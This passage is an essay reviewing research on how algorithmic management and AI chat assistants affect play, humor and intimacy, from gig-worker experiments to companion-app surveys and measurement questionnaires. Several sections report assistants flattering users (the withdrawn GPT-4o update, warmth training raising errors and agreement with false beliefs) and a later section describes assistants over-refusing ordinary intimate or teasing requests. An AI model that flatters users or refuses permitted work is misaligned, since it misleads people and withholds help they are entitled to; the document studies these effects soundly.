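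Experiments provide better evidence about cause and effect. *Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation* (Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies of prosocial motivation, the desire to help other people, with 3,153 participants in total. *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024), an article from the Technical University of Munich, explains that the researchers began with a survey of workers in transportation, distribution and logistics. Those with algorithmic managers were less inclined to help colleagues, even after the researchers accounted for differences such as income and job satisfaction.

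The researchers then paid about 1,000 gig workers to write advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. An algorithm guided and evaluated one randomly chosen group, and a person did the same for the other. Afterward, the researchers invited all the workers to give other people advice on writing slogans. The group under the algorithm offered roughly 20 percent less advice, and the advice was worse. The slogans did not differ significantly in quality, so a company that judged the algorithm only by the slogans would have missed the difference in advice.

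Granulo and colleagues' explanation is that algorithmic management leads people to see others more as objects. This fits what some Amazon workers said about themselves. One man who analyzed warehouse data said he had stopped caring who was behind the numbers.

In another of the studies, participants read about a workplace where a manager either evaluated performance or planned schedules, with or without an algorithm. The algorithm reduced participants' desire to help colleagues only when it was used for evaluation. So an algorithm that staggers breaks may keep colleagues apart without making them less willing to help each other. In the survey, regular social contact protected people from the effect, which suggests a company could limit the damage by leaving people time to talk.

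*Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, by Abel, Dawi and colleagues, reports a narrower effect in a related experiment. The researchers recruited 1,491 American volunteers to write fundraising messages for a nonprofit that works on food insecurity. Volunteers with low commitment put in 11 to 14 percent less effort when an AI evaluated their work instead of a person. In this experiment, helping was the task itself, whereas the gig workers kept up the quality of their slogans and cut back on extra help.

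None of these experiments measured jokes or friendship. The closest measure to intimacy was willingness to help, because intimacy depends partly on responsiveness. But the gig workers were advising strangers online after a single short job. Coworkers who have sat together for years might react less strongly, or they might have more closeness to lose.

### Jokes about the new boss

Surveillance can also give rise to humor, since being watched all day gives workers something to joke about. *La rengaine du mal être au travail* (Taylor and Bain, 2013), the French version of a study of two call centers, describes workers using humor to subvert the workplace order. Call centers were already among the most closely monitored workplaces, so constant measurement doesn't necessarily end joking.

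The sociologist Simon Schaupp saw an automated system replace a human supervisor while he was working on an assembly line in a German factory. In a 2023 post on the Marxist Sociology Blog, he describes a foreman who told him and his coworkers to keep the prescribed distance from each other so they wouldn't talk instead of working. As soon as the foreman left, one of them mimed a Hitler mustache. Half a year later, a screen displayed Schaupp's instructions, lights showed him where to find the parts, and a timer counted tenths of a second. He leaned over to tell his neighbor a joke, but the neighbor was staring at his own screen and didn't notice.

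Schaupp at first took this as proof that the technology was isolating people, but later changed his mind. When the new lights malfunctioned and blinked wildly, one worker called them a replacement Christmas tree and another a disco. Several people started dancing, and from then on they said they worked "at the disco". A smart glove that vibrated when its wearer made a mistake became "the sex toy". A transport robot that kept hitting the racks while making announcements in Dutch became "Fiffi", a stock German name for a stupid dog.

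The jokes let workers show each other that they disliked the system, at little risk, because anyone could say they were only joking. Schaupp argues that the resulting solidarity encouraged bolder resistance, such as unauthorized breaks, and that the workers' resistance led the company to abandon the glove.

Another ethnography, *Rituals of fun and mischief*, sorts the humor of two groups of Swedish meatpackers into jokes, physical joking, clowning, nicknaming and satire. Software that scanned chat messages for jokes would have missed most of the German workers' humor, which included at least nicknaming, satire and some physical clowning on the imaginary dance floor.

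Schaupp's account is good evidence that humor can survive automated supervision, but he didn't count jokes before and after it was introduced. The neighbor who missed his joke and the coworkers at the disco could each be typical of different times of day. New and faulty equipment also gives people more to laugh at than equipment that works, so the jokes might have become rarer once the company fixed the lights.

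Workers may also get less angry at software than at a foreman. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), 382 people did repeated production tasks under a human manager, an AI or a combination. The AI gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40 percent, but this didn't reduce people's motivation or sense of fairness, because they reacted less emotionally to its judgments. The study didn't measure humor, but if mockery of a boss often begins with resentment, workers who resent an AI manager less might also joke about it less.

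### Games built on the employer's number

Some workers make a game of the measurement. In the 1970s, the sociologist Michael Burawoy worked in a factory where operators earned more if they beat a production quota. They called this "making out" and talked about it constantly. Burawoy became so absorbed in the game that he decided the extra money couldn't explain how hard he worked. He also concluded that the game served the company, because workers trying to win stopped thinking about how much of the benefit went to their employer.

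Cameron found two such games in a four-year study of ride-hailing drivers. In the relational game, drivers try to make each trip pleasant, sometimes with gifts or extra services, and keep score with passengers' ratings in the app. In the efficiency game, drivers do nothing extra for passengers and try to earn as much as possible for their time driving. The app is less useful for tracking this, so they make their own tools.

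The two games have opposite effects on how drivers treat passengers, even though all the drivers work under the same kind of software. The relational game may produce some real warmth, but the app rarely matches the same driver and passenger twice, so they have little chance to become friends. Workers still play games, but without much of the company that used to go with them. In making out, Burawoy's coworkers taught newcomers how to play and compared results, while Cameron's drivers had little contact with each other.

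Whether these games are play depends on whether people play them for their own sake. Burawoy went to the factory to earn a living, but he seems to have wanted to beat the quota partly for fun. A driver who gives out gifts because she fears losing her job over a bad rating is just working. If she would keep trying to charm passengers even if the app stopped showing ratings, her game is closer to play. But if she has come to judge whether a trip was pleasant mainly by its rating, this may be value capture.

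The "tricks" that Amazon workers told Cheon and Erickson about are also hard to classify. One worker printed out the barcodes for distant shelves so that she could scan them all without walking. She said she did it because she was worried about her rate, which sounds more like self-defense than play. Another proudly described scanning a single book ten times and then shelving all ten copies together, so that the software recorded him as extremely fast. The tracking also gave him and a friend at a nearby station a new way to look after each other. When one of them stepped away, the other would shelve an item for them so that the system didn't log time off task.

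Cheon and Erickson point out that most of the tricks suit management well enough, because they keep productivity figures high. Employers therefore have a reason to tolerate games like making out, but that reason doesn't apply to banana time. If a company kept such games but lost banana time, its workers might look just as playful to a manager while having less time for each other.

### Shared breaks and a happiness sensor

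A few systems are meant to increase sociability. For his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Understanding the Link Between Changes in Social Support and Changes in Outcomes*, Waber (2011) tested whether a bank's call center would do better if teammates took their breaks together. Employees wore sociometric badges, which record movement, who is face to face with whom, and features of speech such as volume, but not the words. Waber thanks Bank of America and the Japanese company Hitachi, among others, for supporting his research.

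In the first phase, 68 employees kept their usual schedule. Those whose contacts also talked to each other tended to finish calls faster, with a strong correlation between how close-knit their contacts were and call length (−0.61). The total time people spent talking face to face had almost no correlation with call length (−0.06). So if sociability helped, it was because of the kind of group people belonged to, not how much they talked.

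In the second phase, the call center changed its break schedule to bring teammates together. Groups became more close-knit by 0.19 points, a little under half the standard deviation of employees' scores (0.41). Waber compared this phase with the earlier one, so other changes between them might have contributed. When he wrote the thesis, the bank hadn't released call times for the second phase, so he couldn't check its forecast that the new schedule would bring in $15 million a year.

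Later accounts are more confident. Discover magazine describes Bank of America teams "cracking jokes like old friends," credits the shared breaks with a 15 to 20 percent rise in productivity, and reports that annual turnover fell from about 40 percent to 12 percent. Waber's thesis suggests a smaller effect. Calls lasted 263 seconds on average, and in his statistical model from the first phase, a 0.19 increase in the measure of how close-knit groups were was associated with calls about 10 seconds, or 4 percent, shorter. Even that estimate assumes the close-knit groups caused the faster calls. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Did you know peer interaction improves productivity at work* cites a Japanese study of an underperforming call-center team whose productivity rose 13 percent when everyone took breaks together.

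Time for jokes is safe here only while it seems to shorten calls, whatever the true size of the effect. If a manager found that solitary breaks shortened calls slightly more, they would have an equally good reason to separate the team again.

Badges record how long two people talk during a break, but Waber acknowledges that they don't show whether the conversation is about work or how it started. To find out, he spent weeks at an online travel company, partly sitting in the kitchen and taking notes. Personal matters came up in all but one of the conversations he observed there.

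Hitachi went further and used similar sensors to measure happiness. In February 2015, it announced a wearable device that could replace questionnaires by calculating an "organization activation level" from people's behavior (Hitachi, 2015). According to AFP's *In Japan, happiness is... wearable sensors* (2015), the device records movements such as typing and nodding, along with who talks to whom and for how long. The system compares a group's movements with those of groups who say they are happy, and gives a result for the group, not for each person.

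Software later turned the measure into advice. Hitachi's *Workstyle advice from AI helping to raise workplace happiness* (2017) describes a test from June to October 2016 with about 600 people in 26 of the company's sales and marketing departments. An app gave employees personal suggestions about when to arrive and leave, how long meetings should last and how much time to spend at their desks. Measured happiness rose more the following month in departments that used the app more. In the next quarter, departments where the measure had risen beat their order targets by 11 percent on average, while those where it had fallen missed them by 16 percent.

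The company described no comparison group that went without the app. Departments with good prospects might have been livelier and more interested in trying a new app, and might have won more orders even without it. Hitachi was also testing a product it was selling. The advice may have made people happier, but the results are weak evidence that it did.

The measure seems to favor sociable workplaces. Hitachi's Kazuo Yano told Dentsu Ho that call centers where people moved around more during breaks scored higher for happiness and won more orders. A system that maximized this score might therefore recommend longer shared breaks, the opposite of what Amazon's rates encourage. But Yano inferred lively chatter from movement, so the score could fall when friends sit quietly over tea and rise when people nod at the boss's joke.

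*Hitachi AI for Happiness* (2018), a case study from the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, lists as one of Hitachi's rules that a single measure represents happiness "regardless of the type of work or the people involved". This makes departments easy to compare, but it assumes that a happy accounts team moves like a happy sales team, and it doesn't track humor or closeness separately.

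Sensors like these run into legal limits on emotion recognition at work, and they might also discourage some of the humor they seem to reward. The jokes about the disco and the foreman helped workers partly because their managers weren't in on them. People who know that a badge records whom they talk to might be more careful about whom they joke with, even if it doesn't record what they say. Neither Waber nor Hitachi tested this.

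### When managers supply the fun

Companies can also try to add play directly. strategy+business' *Are we having fun at work yet* describes interviews at two European telemarketing firms that gave employees points for each sale, displayed the totals on a leaderboard and awarded prizes such as fancy pens. Many employees found the games annoying or stressful, and some preferred to keep work and play apart. These reactions are consistent with Huizinga's dismissal of play on command.

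In *Mandatory Fun*, Mollick and Rothbard tested a game like this in a field experiment at a technology start-up that sold discounted deals from local businesses. Knowledge at Wharton reports that they emailed 448 salespeople about the 18-day experiment, while strategy+business' *Forced Fun Is No Fun at All* says the study had 242 employees. Professional game developers helped design a basketball-themed contest. Selling to someone who already seemed likely to buy was a "layup" worth a few points, and a harder sale was a "jump shot" worth more. A control group played no game.

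The effect depended on what Mollick and Rothbard call consent, meaning how far people accepted the game and wanted to take part. People who consented felt more positive at work, while the rest felt less positive. Mollick adds in Knowledge at Wharton's *People love games but does gamification work* that performance fell slightly among people who didn't consent.

The researchers could randomly assign people to the game but could not randomly assign consent, so those who accepted it may already have liked games, their managers or basketball. A follow-up laboratory experiment found that consent came partly from seeing the game as legitimate and partly from feeling in control of one's own actions. A company might therefore do better to let employees choose or change a game than to make it more entertaining.

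## Chat assistants and companions: jokes, warmth and closeness

A chat assistant can tell jokes, play word games and respond to a confession at any hour. It might crowd out play, humor and intimacy by leaving them out of its replies, or by replying so well that people seek them less from each other. More than a quarter of American adults use chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes, according to a study that Laine Perfas cites in *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026).

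### How ratings shape an assistant's manner

A language model first learns to predict text, and then companies usually train it on people's preferences. Raters see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second model learns from these choices to score replies, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring ones. If raters tend to choose replies that open with sympathy, the assistant learns to open with sympathy.

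The score usually covers one reply at a time. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this works well when people can judge success immediately, as with a piece of code, but badly for relationships and hard decisions. In one of their examples, a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The reply "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be true. But after several weeks of such replies, the user may have put off looking honestly at the situation, and that delay would not lower the assistant's rating on any single reply.

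Users' approval has the same weakness. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, searched 1.5 million conversations for signs that the AI might be undermining people's judgment, for example by drafting a confrontational message that the user sends unchanged and may later regret. Only about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject, showed potential for severe harm of this kind. But users tended to view the potentially harmful exchanges favorably, so training a system on their approval would do little to prevent them.

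### An opt-in wellbeing mode

Anderson and colleagues want companies to keep their usual assistant as it is and add at least one optional mode that optimizes long-term wellbeing. In this mode, users would choose the assistant's role: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks the problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. If the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it.

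A company could train such a mode most cheaply by scoring single replies for habits that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to see another person's point of view. At greater cost, it could train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The most expensive option is to follow people over time and favor whole conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity. This comes closest to measuring what matters, but it produces far less data than raters, who can each compare many replies in a day. A user can report only once on how a decision turned out, and dozens of replies may have contributed to it.

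Anderson and colleagues suggest five outcomes: less regret, progress toward goals, better self-control, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. They also recommend existing questionnaires, including the PERMA-Profiler. Intimacy could count under relationships, and the PERMA-Profiler includes a question about feeling loved. Neither play nor humor is among the five outcomes, and none of the three roles is a playmate.

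A coach could still joke if that helped people stick to their goals. But an assistant trained to minimize regret might become slightly more solemn, because a joke that falls flat can cause regret and leaving it out would not. The effect on flirting is harder to predict. Flirting depends on ambiguity, which a system that rewards clarity would tend to resolve. But Anderson and colleagues would reward individual replies for, among other things, helping users tolerate ambiguity.

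Anderson and colleagues answer people who fear a moralizing assistant by pointing out that the mode is optional, though they concede that defaults and labels can still steer users. They suggest small, voluntary follow-ups to those who consider long-term measurement too noisy or intrusive, and note that companies already optimize unaudited proxies such as retention. Other critics would leave the training alone and fix the product around it, but Anderson and colleagues expect such fixes to keep conflicting with a model trained for approval.

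Because the mode is optional, users who miss the jokes can switch back. That option helps less if the humor fades gradually and they don't notice. Short follow-ups also leave little room for questions about fun. Anderson and colleagues haven't tested a wellbeing mode, so its effect on humor remains speculative.

### Why an assistant repeats its jokes

In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023), Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke 1,008 times, and more than 90 percent of the answers were the same 25 jokes. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, but later research offers an explanation for the repetition that could apply to any model trained on preferences.

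Companies usually limit how far preference training can move a model from its original version. In the standard mathematical treatment, the best model under such a limit gives each reply a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(score/β)

where a larger β means a stricter limit. If raters like four jokes equally, the scores are the same and the model tells them as often as before. But Jiayi Zhang, Simon Yu and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that raters also slightly favor text that feels familiar, whatever its quality. Suppose this preference adds α × log(original probability) to the score. The new probability is then proportional to the original one raised to the power 1 + α/β.

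If the original model told four equally good jokes 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the time, and α is twice β, the power is 3 and the shares become 64, 27, 8 and 1 percent. The last joke almost disappears even though nobody disliked it. A rater who compares two replies at a time cannot notice the change, because each joke is as good as it was before.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They asked models for several answers and the probability of each, instead of a single answer. This made creative writing, including jokes, 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, which means the models had kept much of their variety.

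Different models can also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers fell into two main groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. If people get their jokes from a few similar models, the jokes in circulation could become less varied even while each user is satisfied.

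The typical joke can still be good when jokes are less varied. In a 2025 experiment by Zhikun Wu, Thomas Weber and Florian Müller, memes made entirely by AI were funnier on average than memes made by people alone or with AI's help, but people made the funniest ones. A company that looked only at average ratings would prefer the AI's memes and could fail to notice that it had lost the funniest ones.

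These 2025 experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and newer models may tell more varied jokes. They also didn't measure whether people who get jokes from an assistant make fewer of their own. A user who tells the assistant about a friend's disastrous camping trip will get different jokes than a user who just asks for one.

### Warmth, flattery and the loss of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. The company withdrew the update within days. It explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Researchers call such unjustified agreement sycophancy.

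On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. In the company's tests, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent. OpenAI also said GPT-5 was less effusive and used fewer emojis. Many users found it cold and curt, and some mourned GPT-4o as they would a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The following week, it made GPT-5 warmer with small touches such as "Good question", and reported no increase in sycophancy in its tests.

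OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. That figure understates demand because people without a subscription couldn't choose the model.

The episode is good evidence that some people care a great deal about an assistant's warmth, but weak evidence that reducing flattery makes an assistant cold. OpenAI changed the model's style, abilities and reply length at once, and removed the old models without warning. On the first day, a fault in the system that chose between versions of GPT-5 made the model seem less capable. People who liked the new manner also had less reason to post about it.

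The warmer GPT-5 suggests that a company can restore some friendliness without restoring flattery, though only OpenAI's own tests support this. But in an earlier experiment, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher trained several models to sound warmer, and the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were also more likely to agree with false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. Training a model for warmth can therefore also make it more flattering, even though the two traits are different.

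### Whether the appeal of warmth lasts

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested what happens when people talk to a warm assistant every weekday for a month. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that acted eager for a relationship. The warmer versions joked more, claimed feelings and shared more about themselves. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the versions for conversations of five to ten minutes.

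After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to like the colder versions more. They found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout. Moderately warm versions were the most popular, so some people may have found the warmest one cloying.

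People with the warmer versions, however, showed more attachment. They felt sadder when their conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and this gap grew over the month. Yet they came to feel less understood by the AI. Four weeks of conversation brought no measurable benefit to their mental or social health.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short comparisons companies use in training overestimate how much people will like a warm assistant later. If a company trained on ratings from the end of the month instead, its assistant would probably become less warm, but not cold, because warmth still had a 4-point advantage by then. The trial can't show whether the assistant would still make jokes, because humor was only one part of the manner that the researchers varied.

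*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) examines how a flattering assistant affects people's other relationships. The experiment had 1,364 participants in four groups. For three weeks, one group discussed personal problems with an AI that agreed with them, one with an AI that stayed neutral and one with an AI that challenged them, while the fourth used none. The three AIs had the same instructions about tone and differed only in how they responded to the user's views.

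People with the agreeable AI ended up less satisfied with their real-world social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent just as much time with other people, so a tracker that counted those hours would not have detected the difference. The researchers' analysis suggests people felt almost as well understood by the AI as by their friends and family, which made their friends and family seem less special.

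In a separate test, 500 people tried all three AIs without knowing which was which, and 54.6 percent picked the agreeable one as the AI they most wanted to continue with. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to praise its objectivity. Some people would presumably choose a coach that disagrees with them, but a company relying on short trials would find flattery more popular.

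### What surveys of companion users show

Companion apps offer closeness more openly. On Character.AI, users talk to invented characters, including friends, lovers and therapists. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, and 237 of them also shared their conversations. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026.

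Only 11.8 percent said companionship was their main reason for using the app, but 51 percent described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". People who used it for companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users, particularly if they used it intensively or told it a lot about themselves. Among users in general, however, heavier use was associated with higher wellbeing. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, but the researchers found no sign that this offset the lower wellbeing associated with having few people to confide in.

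Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), a news article about the study by Zhang and colleagues, reports that some users felt lonelier after seeking support from chatbots. The study surveyed people only once, so it can't show that they became lonelier. Companions may cause loneliness, but people who are already lonely may also be more likely to use them. Zhang and colleagues say that they can't establish cause and effect.

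Intimacy and play are also hard to separate in these conversations. Romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68 percent of the shared sessions. Even among users who came mainly for entertainment, more than half described the chatbot in terms like "friend" or "emotional support". The researchers note that some of the romance may just be part of a story. Someone who writes a vampire melodrama with a chatbot for its own sake is playing, in Reimer's sense. A system that counted romantic messages could easily misclassify this as loneliness.

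*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who remained heavily engaged with companions tended to report lower wellbeing, even after the researchers accounted for their initial wellbeing. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically explained much of the link.

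This fits the idea that chatbots replace human company, but the indirect effects were tiny, about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers also measured time with people in the same survey as later chatbot use, so losing company might have led people to use the chatbot more, for example after their friends moved away. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants didn't return, and their experiences could have been different.

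### What happens when researchers assign a chatbot or take one away

Randomized trials address this problem by randomly assigning people to use a companion or not. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either chatted with a companion or played word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The groups did not differ overall in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. During the first two weeks, the companion group reported a growing desire to connect with other people.

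*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial had 183 participants and that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. So a little simulated company each day doesn't seem to do much harm to people who hadn't chosen it. The trial is weaker evidence about lonely people who talk to a companion for hours. The comparison group also had something new to do each day, so the trial can't show how either activity compares with ordinary life.

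Other experiments have found short-term benefits. Julian De Freitas and colleagues report in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. This matters most for someone who would otherwise have talked to nobody, because the companion then supplements human closeness rather than replacing a call to a friend.

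The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned nearly 1,000 people to different versions of ChatGPT and kinds of conversation for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and to socialize less. But participants chose how much to use it, so this finding is only a correlation, like those from the Character.AI surveys.

The strongest evidence that AI assistants displace human contact comes from an experiment in which people stopped using them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. They paid one randomly chosen group to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 assistant websites.

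| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI (SD) |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14, statistically inconclusive |
| Mood and general wellbeing | No significant change |

The effect on loneliness was small. A randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than one from the other group about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. The effect was still present two weeks after the experiment, at 0.16 SD. People didn't work less, so the extra company doesn't seem to have interfered with their jobs.

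Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of consulting an AI. Asking a relative for a recipe can start a longer conversation, but only 7.7 percent of the written answers mentioned turning to people in this way. Others described more free time or being more present in conversation. About 42 percent reported little or no change in their social lives.

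A company that tracked only mood and general wellbeing would have missed the difference between the groups. This is the clearest case so far of general measures missing a change in people's contact with each other, though the experiment didn't measure how much they confided or joked.

The experiment also has limits. Participants knew what they had given up and may have made an effort to see people, especially those in the two-week group, who earned $80 if they complied. About 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group. The researchers also removed assistants altogether, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an assistant optimized wellbeing instead of approval and perhaps suggested calling the father.

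### Claude users over six months

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) found that Claude users' wellbeing was more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again six months later, asking about life satisfaction, competence, sense of self and relationships, according to *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

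People who used AI deliberately and felt in control of it scored higher on all four measures. The strongest correlation, with sense of self, was 0.36. Time spent, active days and number of conversations had no clear link to wellbeing. Over the six months, only people's sense of competence fell significantly, from 4.21 to 4.12. Relationships showed no significant change, although 7 percent of people described turning to AI instead of asking someone for help.

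This is mildly reassuring about intimacy, since a collapse in relationships would probably have shown up. But the study had no holdout group, and everyone was already using Claude when it began. If assistants had replaced some conversations before March, relationships could have stayed steady at that lower level during the study. Zhao and colleagues found an effect only by comparing people who stopped with people who didn't.

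The correlation with deliberate use may also arise because using AI deliberately protects people, or because people whose lives are going well find it easier to control their habits. A playful user might not score well for deliberateness. Someone who opens Claude for no particular reason and spends twenty minutes inventing a national anthem for their cat isn't pursuing a goal, but may be enjoying it very much.

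### Simulated intimacy and excessive caution

Companies that worry about simulated intimacy can make their assistants refuse to flirt, discourage attachment or direct users toward other people. Evidence from Kirk and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues gives them some reason to do so. In the interview with Laine Perfas, the psychologist Anat Perry argues that people need friction from their friends, who will tell them when it's time to get out of bed or apologize. An assistant that always takes the user's side doesn't provide that friction.

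But a cautious assistant could also discourage closeness between people. Refusing to answer a question about sex, or to help someone write a suggestive note to their wife, interferes with real intimacy, whereas refusing to play a user's lover limits simulated intimacy. Teasing is often how friends provide the friction Perry describes, so an assistant that removes every insult from a birthday message to an old friend may also remove the affection.

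In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that restrictions meant to protect people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many others. The company planned to allow erotica for verified adults that December, but postponed the change.

FLARE, a group for people with AI companions, reports that 65 percent of those it surveyed were affected both physically and emotionally when safety rules interrupted an intimate moment with an AI. People who answer such a survey probably care more than most users about these relationships, so the figure can't show how common the distress is. It also concerns closeness with a chatbot, and none of the trials described here measured whether a cautious assistant makes people flirt, tease or talk about sex less with each other.

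How much users lose from a restriction depends partly on how many conversations it affects. In an earlier study of 4.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic counted interpersonal advice, coaching, counseling, companionship and sexual or romantic role-play as emotional uses. *Claude for Affective Use*, a summary of that study, reports that these made up 2.9 percent of conversations, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1 percent. A ban on role-play would affect few conversations with Claude but a large share of those on Character.AI. Too much caution in advice about real relationships could affect many more of Claude's conversations.

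## How play, humor and intimacy can be measured, and what long-run data show

In their experiment, Zhao and colleagues detected a change with questions about loneliness and company, but not with questions about mood and general wellbeing. So play, humor and intimacy may seem hard to measure partly because companies seldom ask about them. Psychologists have questionnaires for all three, and national surveys have tracked some aspects of them for decades.

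### Questionnaires for each good

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results. Researchers check whether its items agree with each other, or give it to the same people twice and compare the answers. A reliability of 1 would be perfect, and psychologists usually accept about 0.7 or 0.8 for research.

| Questionnaire | What it measures | Sample item | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Measure of Adult Playfulness | How playful people consider themselves | "I am a playful person." | At least 0.8 between items |
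| Humor Styles Questionnaire | Four habitual uses of humor | "If someone makes a mistake, I will often tease them about it." | About 0.8, between items and over time |
| Inclusion of Other in the Self scale | Closeness to one other person | Seven pairs of circles that overlap more and more | About 0.8 over two weeks |
| Perceived Partner Responsiveness Scale | Feeling understood and cared for by a partner | "My partner really listens to me." | About 0.9 between items |

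The playfulness measure, which the psychologist René Proyer published in 2012, has only five items. But it mostly measures what kind of person someone is, and a playful person can go a month without playing. It also can't show whether someone did a particular activity for its own sake. The experiments on rewards test that better, because they measured how long people kept doing a puzzle once nobody was paying them.

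Rod Martin and colleagues designed the Humor Styles Questionnaire in 2003 to separate friendly humor from hostile humor. It has 32 items, and the one in the table counts toward an "aggressive" score. Respondents describe only their own humor, so the questionnaire doesn't measure how other people take it. Old friends who enjoy teasing each other over every mistake may therefore score as aggressive, and a bully may sincerely report that he only jokes to cheer people up.

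The overlapping circles, from a 1992 paper by Arthur Aron and colleagues, take a few seconds to complete. People choose the pair that best describes their relationship, but their choice doesn't show whether the two people confide in each other. The responsiveness scale, which Reis helped develop, is closer to Reis and Shaver's account of intimacy. But it measures only how one person feels, so a flattering chatbot could score well without any mutual closeness, as the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests.

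### Diaries, phone prompts and microphones

Diaries record specific events instead of general habits. In a 1999 study by Martin and Nicholas Kuiper, 80 adults recorded each time they laughed for three days and averaged about 18 laughs a day. The psychologist Robert Provine found that people laugh about 30 times as often in company as alone, and that most laughter in conversation follows ordinary remarks, not jokes. A count of laughs may therefore measure company more than humor. It also doesn't distinguish laughing with someone from laughing at them.

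In momentary sampling, researchers use the same kind of phone prompts as for momentary mood reports, but also ask people what they are doing. If the user of the sleep app gets six prompts over 16 waking hours, the chance that at least one arrives during the last two hours of Thursday's dinner is about 55 percent. Over four Thursdays, about three prompts would arrive in those hours. A researcher could use them to ask who was there, whether anyone had just laughed and whether the user would rather be somewhere else. But a prompt could also interrupt an intimate moment, such as when a friend has just started talking about their divorce.

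Time diaries cover a whole day. For the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), interviewers phoned about 6,100 people in 2025 and asked each to recount the previous day in order. Apart from some childcare, the survey records only the main activity at any moment, so joking while washing the dishes counts as housework. The Thursday dinner would count as eating and drinking, not socializing, although the interviewer would note who was there. Interviewers generally don't ask who was present during private activities, so the diary is of little use for studying sex.

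Microphones can record laughter and conversation that people forget to write down. The psychologist Matthias Mehl developed a recorder that captures 30 seconds of sound about every 12 minutes, and research assistants then listen for both. A one-week study of 1,000 people would produce roughly 4,500 hours of sound.

Software could detect laughter from audio instead, but laughter is rare enough to make this difficult. Eighteen laughs of two seconds each take up 36 of the 57,600 seconds in a 16-hour waking day. A detector that catches 90 percent of those seconds and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would find about 32 seconds of real laughter and 58 seconds of something else, such as coughing or a television audience. Even a perfect detector would not show why people laughed, which can depend on a joke that only two friends share.

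Signals from other sensors are also hard to interpret. *AI-Driven Analysis of the Effects of Recreational Activities to Well-Being* (Site and Lipping, 2026) reviews studies that try to infer wellbeing from signals such as heart rate, sweat and movement. One study used how long people with dementia spoke during a session with a robot as a sign of joy and excitement. Another used teenagers' phone data to detect several disorders, including gaming disorder, so it could identify harmful gaming but not enjoyable gaming. Site and Lipping explain that researchers train such models on questionnaire answers. A model trained to predict a mood scale will therefore tend to miss whatever the scale leaves out.

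### Cost, inaccuracy and reactivity

Calling something "hard to measure" can mean that measuring it is expensive, gives wrong results, or changes it. People often confuse these difficulties, which need different solutions.

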